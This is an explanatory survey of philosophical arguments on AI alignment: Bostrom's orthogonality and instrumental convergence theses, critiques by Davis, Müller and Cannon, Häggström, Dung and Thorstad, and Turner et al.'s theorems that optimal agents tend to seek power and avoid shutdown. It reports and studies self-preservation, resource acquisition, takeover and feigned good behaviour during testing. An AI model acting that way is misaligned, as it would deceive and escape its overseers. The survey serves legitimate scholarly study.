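# Conceptual AI alignment arguments in philosophy journals and academic books

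## Conceptual arguments about alignment and where they were published

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value, and the study of how to do this. Technical alignment research now appears largely at refereed annual machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, whose proceedings are the field's main publications. Several of the best-known arguments for worrying about alignment were instead published in philosophy journals and books. The most famous of these books are *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It is unclear whether machine learning researchers, who are best placed to act on such arguments, give any weight to philosophy journals or books.

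Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, divides the alignment problem into two parts in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The technical part is how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values or principles to choose, given that people disagree about them. The technical worry dates back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Gabriel quotes, warned that anyone using a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. Gabriel's paper is about the normative part, whereas Bostrom and Russell write mostly about what happens if the technical part goes wrong.

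### What makes an argument conceptual

A conceptual argument relies on definitions, reasoning and thought experiments, with no new experiment or dataset. In *The Superintelligent Will*, for example, Nick Bostrom (2012) considers a very capable AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. More computers would let it calculate more decimals, so it would have a reason to acquire resources that people need, even though nobody gave it a hostile goal. Readers can check this reasoning without running anything, and critics have to dispute a definition or an inference, or argue that real systems are nothing like this one.

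Like a conceptual argument, a theorem involves no experiment, but it follows with certainty from assumptions stated mathematically. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved, for a standard formal model of decision-making, that in certain kinds of environment most possible goals make it optimal to keep options open. People who dispute such a result question whether the model resembles the AI systems that people build, rather than whether the premises are plausible.

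Gabriel argues that following instructions to the letter is a poor aim for an AI, and supports this with an experiment from 2016. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing computer game called CoastRunners, and the agent went in circles, collecting a high score and never finishing the race. Gabriel's paper is still conceptual because other researchers ran the experiment.

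A forecast assigns a probability to an event, often by a given date. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at roughly 5%, and later raised it to above 10%. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The report also makes a conceptual argument for why the danger is possible, and someone could accept every step of that argument and still think Carlsmith's numbers are far too high or too low.

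### How each outlet checks a text

Philosophy journals send manuscripts to specialist referees, and the referees and author are not told each other's names. At *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* (PhiMiSci), a representative example, the *Editorial Procedure* requires at least two reviewers for each manuscript and gives them four weeks. PhiMiSci's *Author Guidelines* set no formal word limit, but the editors expect most papers to be between 4,000 and 10,000 words and will not consider any above 20,000. *Philosophy & Technology* reports an average review time of three months.

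*Minds and Machines* is the most important journal for alignment and published both Bostrom's 2012 paper and Gabriel's. In its *Aims and scope*, the journal encouraged authors to take strong stands on controversial issues, allowed important articles to exceed the normal length and invited critical responses to earlier pieces. Philosophers do much of their checking through such responses, because a referee can catch a bad inference but can seldom settle whether a premise is true. A more recent scope statement, reproduced in MyHuiban's *Journal Information*, describes a philosophy journal that seeks "conceptual analyses" and uses double-blind review for every submission. The journal reported a median of 27 days to a first decision, which presumably includes papers the editors rejected quickly. It received Gabriel's paper on 22 February 2020 and accepted it six months later, on 26 August.

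Bostrom's paper took a less usual route. Bostrom was an invited speaker at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, held in Thessaloniki in October 2011, and the journal devoted a special volume to papers from it. In his *Introduction* to that volume, the organiser, Vincent Müller (2012), describes the contents as leading invited papers. An invitation did not guarantee publication. PT-AI's *Publication of Conference Papers*, the organiser's notice to authors, set a second round of reviewing from 4 December 2011 to 15 January 2012. Participants could choose which papers to review and were asked for a score, a confidence rating and some comments, for which "a few lines should normally suffice". PT-AI also lists Bostrom as a programme committee member. Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees, so people certainly did review the paper, but six weeks of reviewing among conference participants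 is probably a lighter test than most readers would expect of a "peer-reviewed journal article".

According to the Association of University Presses' handbook, *Best Practices for Peer Review of Scholarly Books* (2022), an editor at a university press normally obtains two reports from outside experts, the author responds, and a board of academics decides whether the press may publish. The reviewers generally know who the author is, since a whole book is hard to anonymize, and editors ask them to consider the author's earlier work too. An author's reputation can therefore help a book, whereas it should not help an anonymous journal submission. Oxford University Press follows this pattern for monographs, with at least two reviews, a response from the author, and then approval by the Delegates, a body of Oxford academics from many disciplines. Cambridge University Press also asks for at least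 two outside reviewers, and a committee of Cambridge academics approves its contracts.

Approval of this kind does not imply endorsement. Louise Richardson, then Vice-Chancellor of Oxford and chair of the Delegates, wrote in Oxford University Press' *Foreword by the Vice-Chancellor* (2022) that Delegates sometimes advocate publishing a book whose arguments they strongly disagree with.

Editors at a trade press decide whether to publish a book based on its quality and whether it will sell. They may consult experts, but no academic board has to approve the book.

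Machine learning conferences review papers on a fixed schedule. In its *Call For Papers 2026*, NeurIPS set deadlines of 4 May for abstracts and 6 May for full papers, with decisions on 24 September. Several reviewers report on each paper, overseen by area chairs and senior area chairs, according to the NeurIPS (2026) handbook. Papers may run to nine pages, including figures but not references or technical appendices, and NeurIPS will not review longer ones. This leaves little room for an argument that requires defining terms and answering objections. By comparison, an article on superhuman machine intelligence by the philosopher David Chalmers fills 59 pages of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

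The conference takes twenty weeks from deadline to decision, which is similar to Gabriel's six months. Journals and conferences differ more in how an author can use an objection. A journal editor can ask for a rewritten paper and return it to the same referees, sometimes more than once. At a conference the author usually gets one chance to reply, and a rejected paper has to wait for the next deadline. NeurIPS also runs a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about what people should do.

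Preprints and forum posts have no referees. Volunteer moderators on a preprint server check that a submission is scholarly and belongs to the right subject, spending perhaps a minute on each paper, but forum posts don't get even this check. In computer science, the largest preprint server now accepts position papers and surveys only after a journal or conference has reviewed and accepted them. On LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed alignment, the post *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* shared Gabriel's preprint with a note that the poster had not yet read all of it.

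That preprint was posted in January 2020, a month before *Minds and Machines* received the paper. Alignment researchers could read and discuss it before any of the journal's referees had seen it, and a referee who followed the field might well have known who wrote it. Carlsmith's report has circulated as a preprint since June 2022 and was revised in August 2024. In *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, Carlsmith announced a condensed text for an essay collection from Oxford University Press. When an argument has appeared in two or three forms, it is hard to tell which of them persuaded readers.

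### Who published the two books

Oxford University Press, an academic publisher, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. Viking, a trade press, published *Human Compatible* in October 2019, according to Library Journal's review and the book's WorldCat record.

The standing of *Human Compatible* rests on Russell's position in AI, not on academic review of the book. Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook that both Bostrom (2012) and Gabriel (2020) cite. He also directs CHAI, a research centre on the subject. Its announcement, *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019), presents the book as Russell's explanation of why he came to see his own discipline as a threat to the human species. An AI researcher would find that harder to dismiss from Russell than from an outsider. His position is a reason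 to listen to him, but it does not show that anyone had checked the reasoning. Some of the book's technical ideas had been reviewed separately, as conference papers.

Oxford's imprint on *Superintelligence* also calls for some caution, because the press's published policy describes how it handles monographs, and it lists *Superintelligence* among its general-interest titles. University presses have more latitude with such books. AUPresses allows editors to go ahead occasionally without peer review for works aimed at general readers, though it wants this to be rare, and it suggests that reviewers of a trade title might consider its contribution to public debate or the author's skill as a storyteller. It is therefore reasonable to infer that academics approved the book, but less safe to infer that specialists checked each argument. The evidence of scholarly review is stronger for chapter 7,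 which Oxford University Press's contents list titles "The Superintelligent Will", the same title as a paper Bostrom had already published in *Minds and Machines*.

### The main texts by date

- 2008: Stephen Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives*, in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevent it.
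- 2008: Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume. People wrongly expect an AI to have human-like motives.
- 2010: David Chalmers, *The Singularity*, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Machines more intelligent than humans could design machines more intelligent still.
- 2012: Nick Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will*, in *Minds and Machines*. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and many different goals give an agent similar reasons to gain resources.
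- 2014: Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, from Oxford University Press. An intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains would be very hard to control.
- 2019: Stuart Russell, *Human Compatible*, from Viking. Machines should be uncertain about what people want and should learn it from human behaviour.
- 2020: Iason Gabriel, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, in *Minds and Machines*. The main task for theorists is to find principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair.
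- 2025: Joseph Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press collection. A sequence of premises leads from capable, goal-directed AI to human disempowerment.

Oxford University Press published three of the eight works and *Minds and Machines* published two. None came from a machine learning conference. Omohundro spoke at a specialist meeting for people interested in human-level AI. The circle of writers was also small in the early years. Bostrom co-edited the volume that contains Yudkowsky's chapter, and his 2012 paper cites Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Chalmers. Publication in several respected venues may therefore reflect fewer independent judgements than the list suggests.

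### Three senses of credibility

Calling an argument credible to machine learning researchers can mean that they have heard of it and think a serious person might discuss it, or that they accept it. It can also mean that they build on it, by designing an experiment around it, proving something about it or choosing a research problem because of it.

A researcher can know an argument without accepting it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, knew the argument in Russell's book well enough to write an essay against it in the *New York Times* in 2019. A researcher can also build on an argument while doubting its conclusion. For example, someone could publish good mathematics on how an AI would respond to an off switch while believing that a catastrophe is very unlikely. And a researcher who accepts that advanced AI is dangerous may do nothing about it at work.

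Each sense needs its own kind of evidence. A survey can measure whether people recognise an argument and whether they agree with it. Evidence of use is found in papers and research programmes, but citations are a rough guide at best, since authors often cite a famous book in an introduction and never return to it. None of this evidence shows what made an argument credible. A researcher who accepts Bostrom's conclusion would give the same survey answer whether they came to accept it after reading *Superintelligence*, talking to a colleague or watching a model misbehave in the laboratory.

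## Bostrom's case that intelligence does not guarantee good goals

In a 2012 paper, Bostrom uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily recognise that harming people is wrong and refrain from doing so. The thesis concerns final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, not instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that nearly any combination of the two is possible. For example, a highly intelligent agent could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal.

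### What the thesis claims

By "intelligence" Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent can have plenty of this skill and use it for absurd ends. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be an excellent planner. Much of the later criticism is about whether a dangerous machine could be intelligent in only this narrow sense.

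Bostrom adds several caveats. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent also needs processing power to connect a goal to its decisions. An intelligent mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, Bostrom limits the thesis to logical possibility, so it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal, including one that respects humans.

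### The Humean argument and its fallbacks

The objection that Bostrom most wants to block has two premises:

1. A sufficiently intelligent agent will acquire certain beliefs, such as the belief that killing people is wrong.
2. These beliefs will necessarily motivate the agent to act on them.

If both are true, a sufficiently intelligent agent will be motivated not to kill people, whatever goal its designers gave it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would reject the second premise because he thought a belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On his view, reasoning can show you how to satisfy your desires but doesn't determine what they are.

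Many philosophers disagree with Hume, so Bostrom offers three ways his claim could hold even if Hume is wrong. An agent's moral beliefs might motivate it, but some other desire might override them. A highly intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs. Or engineers might build a system that pursues a goal without having anything like human beliefs and desires. Bostrom makes a similar argument about objective moral facts. Even if nobody could fully understand such facts without obeying them, an agent might be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them.

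Bostrom needs only one of these fallbacks to work. The second looks weakest, because a superintelligence is supposed to outperform people in nearly every domain of interest, presumably including moral reasoning.

### Armstrong's defence and some hard cases

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended the thesis much more fully in *General Purpose Intelligence*, published in the philosophy journal *Analysis and Metaphysics*. He starts by admitting that the thesis "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to be much less efficient could start at any level of intelligence, but it would not stay there, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent. Other goals are too complicated, because no agent can act intelligently on a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that takes twenty years to check what it is.

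Armstrong therefore defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. A reader who commented on the LessWrong draft of *General purpose intelligence* suggested an even more modest version, that if an agent with some goal is possible, then a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. The argument for AI risk probably requires only this version, since nobody is worried about goals that no mind could hold.

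Armstrong argues for the narrower thesis in three stages. The first is purely theoretical. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that collects as much reward as possible, and it works with any reward signal. No real computer could run AIXI, but one can imagine a similar super-agent designing a practical AI to pursue the super-agent's goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some goals this designer must fail, and that a wealthy, highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years to try.

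The second stage concerns human-level AI. People have had an enormous range of goals, and Armstrong thinks anyone able to build a human-level AI could build one with any goal that some human has had. Threats extend the range further, because someone with a gun to their head will put great effort and skill into almost any task, and a programmer could put the equivalents of the gunman and the hostage into a single system.

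For superhuman AI, Armstrong imagines an "oracle" that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a human-level AI with an arbitrary goal. The AI asks the oracle what would happen if it took each available action, then picks the one that best serves its goal. The combined system is a superintelligent agent with that goal. To avoid this conclusion, a critic has to claim that nobody could build an oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

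This is the best of Armstrong's arguments, because it builds the worrying agent out of parts that most critics already accept. But it assumes that a designer can separate the part that predicts from the part that chooses, which may not hold for a mind that learned to do both at once. Armstrong also says that the arguments do not prove the thesis for AIs that people could build. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

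### What *Superintelligence* adds

An agent with a terrible goal and no power is not much of a threat. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, Bostrom's book combines the orthogonality thesis with two other claims: that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that agents with many different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the conclusion as the claim that if machine intelligence rapidly improves itself to a superhuman level, which is a serious possibility, then existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.

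The philosopher Paul Thorn, who reviewed the book, explains a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and resources large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom thinks one system might get this far ahead because its intelligence could grow very quickly. As Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, describes the model, the growth rate is the effort that goes into improving the system ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"):

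dI/dt = O/R

At first, human developers supply most of the effort (O) that goes into improving the system. After a crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so O increases with the system's intelligence (I). If O is proportional to I and the difficulty of improvement (R) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises fast enough, growth slows down instead. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how R changes as systems improve, which the equation doesn't specify.

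Brundage's review in *Futures* collects doubts about whether AI could take over rapidly. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single project could improve all of them much faster than the rest of the world does. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher, suggested in 2015 that exponentially growing complexity might block AI progress. Brundage concluded that Bostrom had not settled the issue but had shown that a rapid takeover was plausible enough to study.

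The book also adds a second point, that what people value is hard to write down. In an example from Armstrong that Brundage quotes, an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" entombs everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. To rule this out, a programmer would have to define happiness in terms a computer can use, and philosophers have never agreed on a definition. Bostrom therefore considers indirect methods, such as telling the AI to work out what people would want if they were better informed and more like the people they wish they were. Thorn thinks the AI would also need a standard for what counts as evidence, because an AI with excellent goals could still do great harm if it was badly wrong about the world.

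*Superintelligence* argues that good behaviour during testing does not prove that a system has good goals. A system with bad goals might understand that its developers would change it or shut it down if they found out, which would give it a reason to behave well for as long as they could stop it. A system with good goals would behave well too, so passing the test is weak evidence of good goals, at least if the system is capable enough to recognise its situation.

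### Ernest Davis on whether ethics is hard

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote a much more critical review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He praises the book's survey of possible routes to superintelligence but objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit. Davis also doubts that more intelligence always brings more power. He points out that elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not rule over them, and argues that a faster machine only saves time, because a slower one could eventually do the same work.

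The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had long argued for taking AI risk seriously, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The reply points out that Bostrom offers the equations only as illustrations, and that saving time can be an enormous advantage. AI scientists that thought a million times faster than humans could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI concedes that physical experiments could slow them down, for example if they had to build a particle accelerator first.

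Davis's most interesting objection is about ethics. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be extremely good at manipulating people, which requires understanding what people consider moral. Davis writes that if an AI understands human morality, it is hard to see the technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality. He suggests choosing a group of admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI can't manipulate their preferences, and telling the AI not to do anything that most of them would seriously have disapproved of. He says he would feel safer with an AI guided by the morality of 1700 than with one that worked out its own.

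MIRI answers that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Programmers also have to rely on their own clumsy definitions if they define "disapproval" before the AI is intelligent. If they wait and ask the AI to interpret the instruction, they need some other reason to trust its answer.

Davis has the stronger argument on part of this exchange. Language models that learn from human writing can discuss moral questions fluently, though nobody defined "wrong" for them in machine code. This makes Bostrom's argument about definitions seem weaker. But the orthogonality thesis depends instead on MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring, which the models' fluency does not undermine.

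### Does the argument use two senses of intelligence?

Vincent Müller, who organised the 2011 conference behind Bostrom's paper, and Michael Cannon do not think the orthogonality thesis is false. They think it is irrelevant. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument for existential risk to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
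2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They accept the first premise if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, and the second if it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If the word means something different in each premise, the conclusion does not follow.

To show why the difference matters, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. To be dangerous, the program has to think about more than the board. It might realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think this far beyond the game would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. People regularly reflect on their goals and revise them, and Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a more intelligent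 system would not do the same.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argued that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its final goal but would seldom have a reason to change it. Suppose an AI that wants to maximise the number of paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and by that standard switching is nearly always a mistake.

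The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a similar reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, a paper in the journal *Analysis*. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at writing ethics papers and still not care about their conclusions.

In some cases, however, an AI may have a reason to change its goals. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and offers to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximiser accepts for the sake of the paperclips. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue more generally that such reasons can arise when other agents can partly observe an AI's goals. In highly competitive environments, AIs might converge on nearly the same goals. This counts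 against the idea that goals vary freely over time, but Miller and colleagues say it does not weaken the case that AI is risky.

Häggström and Dung successfully answer the charge of ambiguity. A system that is good at achieving goals across many domains is intelligent in a sense that fits both premises, and it can reason about ethics extensively. But their reply assumes that the system has a definite final goal before it starts reflecting. Häggström admits that his defence is somewhat circular here, because the possibility of stable final goals is part of the theory he is defending. People often do not know their final goals, and the same might be true of an AI.

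### Moral realism and Häggström's other challenges

*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) considers four challenges to the theory. The first is that goals can refer to themselves, which can produce contradictions like the ones that led Armstrong to narrow the thesis. The second, from the physicist Max Tegmark, is that a goal stated in everyday terms might stop making sense once an AI understands what the world is really made of. The third is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. The fourth is that human motivation is messy and does not divide neatly into final and instrumental goals. Häggström judged the challenges "far from conclusive" but thought they justified caution about any prediction of what an AI would want.

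Moral realism is the most serious of these challenges to Bostrom's case, but it wouldn't by itself guarantee that an intelligent agent has good goals. Häggström points out that two other claims must be true. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover the moral truths, and knowing them must compel it to act on them. Philosophers call the second claim moral internalism.

Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, roughly 27% of these specialists would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

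Dung also argues that internalism would not protect anyone. Internalists usually accept that someone could know a great deal about moral theory and feel no pull to be good. They deny only that this person makes genuine moral judgements. If an AI announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalists could say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, so the case would not refute their view. Dung's argument is a good reply to internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, but it works less well against Kant's view, which Müller and Cannon mention, that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motivation to act on it.

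Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not be good for humans. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality requires maximizing pleasure. As Häggström recounts, such an AI would have moral reasons to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests giving up almost all of the accessible universe for this purpose and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves.

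### A possibility and not a probability

If the thesis is true, possible AIs include highly intelligent ones with terrible goals and, as Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* points out, highly intelligent ones with good goals. The thesis does not establish which kind people are more likely to build. Häggström defends the argument for existential risk only as showing that the probability of catastrophe is not zero. His own estimate of around 10% over the next hundred years relies on a separate book.

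*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the modest claim about possibility and then proceeding as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated in practice. Bostrom's footnote on logical possibility avoids this mistake. But in the same paper, he also asserts that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is a claim about what people are likely to build, and he gives no argument for it. The claim is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, but much less obvious if a system learns from an enormous amount of human writing.

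Dung discusses a reason to think that training could make good goals more likely. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests, as a hypothesis, that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. He draws partly on evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, highly capable systems might acquire moral abilities by default, and the orthogonality thesis could be true without being very worrying. Dung again answers that moral abilities are different from moral goals.

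Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, provides some evidence for Bostrom's claim. Dung notes that developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, including a pointless one, as with the boat that went in circles to collect points. It is still an open question whether such varied rewards could also produce the broad real-world abilities of a superintelligence. For systems that learn mainly by imitating examples, it is not even clear what would count as a final goal. If only some kinds of training can produce general intelligence, a superintelligence would have a narrower range of possible goals than Bostrom's graph suggests, although those goals would not have to be good.

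## Instrumental convergence in a philosophy journal and at a machine learning conference

Bostrom's 2012 paper in *Minds and Machines* argues that we can predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour even if it could have almost any final goal, because agents with very different final goals would often need the same things to achieve them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. In 2021 NeurIPS published a set of theorems that make a version of it precise, and philosophers have since written detailed replies to both the paper and the theorems.

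### Bostrom's five goals

Bostrom says that attaining certain things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. In the same sentence, he infers that these things "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

Bostrom credits the underlying idea to Omohundro's two 2008 papers on "basic AI drives", but avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. An action can serve many of a person's goals without the person feeling an urge to do it, as with filing a tax return.

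Bostrom lists five convergent goals and gives exceptions to most of them:

- Self-preservation. An agent that still exists next year can work towards its goal next year. Software that can copy itself may not care which copy survives.
- Keeping its final goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later. It might still adopt a new goal, such as honouring its promises, so that others will trade with it.
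- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, but an agent with reliable advisers may not need it.
- Better technology. This lets an agent get more out of the same inputs, if the benefits exceed the cost of developing it.
- Resources. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything it wanted.

Acquiring resources is the instrumental goal that matters most to the argument that AI is dangerous, because people need resources too. Bostrom argues that even a modest goal could create an unlimited demand for them. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and then use more resources to recount them. Each recount is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no better use for the resources.

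Bostrom makes his strongest predictions about a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can expand using few resources, such as by sending out space probes that copy themselves. He accepts that an agent competing with others of similar power might not find expansion worthwhile. He never specifies how wide a "wide range" of goals is, and gives no way to calculate how likely any of this behaviour would be.

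### What Turner and colleagues proved

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the claim precise enough to prove. They first posted the paper in December 2019, and it appeared at NeurIPS two years later. They attribute the hypothesis to Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell, and cite sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who think people are merely imagining human motives in machines.

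The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Such a process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time, with future rewards weighted by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. Rewards beyond the next step count for little when γ is near 0, and distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones when γ is near 1.

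Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s, γ) be the most reward that an agent can expect to collect starting from state s, and let R(s) be the reward for s itself. The power of a state is then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

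In a toy example, an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it enters state A, which could represent being switched off, and stays there forever. If it goes right, it reaches a junction, from which it can enter B, C or D and stay there forever. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, A is worth 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. At the junction the agent can choose the best of three states, and the best of three random numbers averages 3/4, so the junction's power is 3/4.

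There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states. If only the long run matters, an optimal agent goes to A in the 6 cases where A has the highest reward, and goes right in the other 18. Going right is therefore optimal for three quarters of the reward functions, even though none of them is defined in terms of power or survival.

Turner and colleagues use the word "most" in a similar but weaker sense. Going right is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many reshufflings of its rewards among the states favour going right as favour going left. The proof pairs the reshufflings. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns any order in which A is best into one in which B is best, so the reshufflings that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right. In the toy example the ratio is three to one in favour of right, but the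 definition only guarantees that right has at least as many as left.

Two of the results hold at every discount rate. The first is that a state with more options than another has more power for most reward functions. A state has more options if the futures available from it include a copy of those available from the other, once the states are relabeled. The second result is that an action that keeps more options open, in the same sense, is optimal for most reward functions, provided that the agent cannot reach the same places in some other way.

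Real environments seldom contain such exact copies. The theorem that Turner and colleagues call their main result therefore applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Only the states that such an agent keeps visiting in the long run affect this average. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, an optimal agent tends to end up in the larger set.

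These models usually represent being switched off as a single state with no exit, so an optimal agent avoids it for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. In one position, going left kills the player, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's scoring system.

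These results are not true by definition. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

They also write that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems assume a finite environment, an agent that can observe all of it, and an optimal policy. Optimality is a strong assumption. In an appendix, they note that some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. The claim that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense is only a conjecture.

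### Useful, pursued, or pursued to the point of catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people who cite instrumental convergence often prove one thing and rely on another. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

1. Certain things, such as power, would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
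2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

Arguments for existential catastrophe, including Carlsmith's, depend on the third claim. Bostrom's definition contains only the first two, and several later authors define instrumental convergence as the first alone. Thorstad illustrates the difference with money. It would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money, fewer would seriously harm others to get it, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world.

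The comparison is fair only if an AI would have scruples like Thorstad's. A machine whose only goal is paperclips has no competing value to restrain it. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether advanced AI systems will have a single overriding goal or a mixture of goals that includes some concern for people.

Thorstad expects something closer to the mixture. He told GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, a scenario from Russell's book. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring applies here too, so the answer is only weak evidence of how a system would act if it could gain something by ignoring those reasons.

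Even the claim that power is useful may need more support. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. An action might promote a goal by making it more likely to be achieved, or by fitting it well. Sharadin doubts that either account can support the dangerous kind of convergence.

### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

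*Instrumental divergence* (Gallow, 2024), published in *Philosophical Studies*, also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he would rather have the time it would take. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first.

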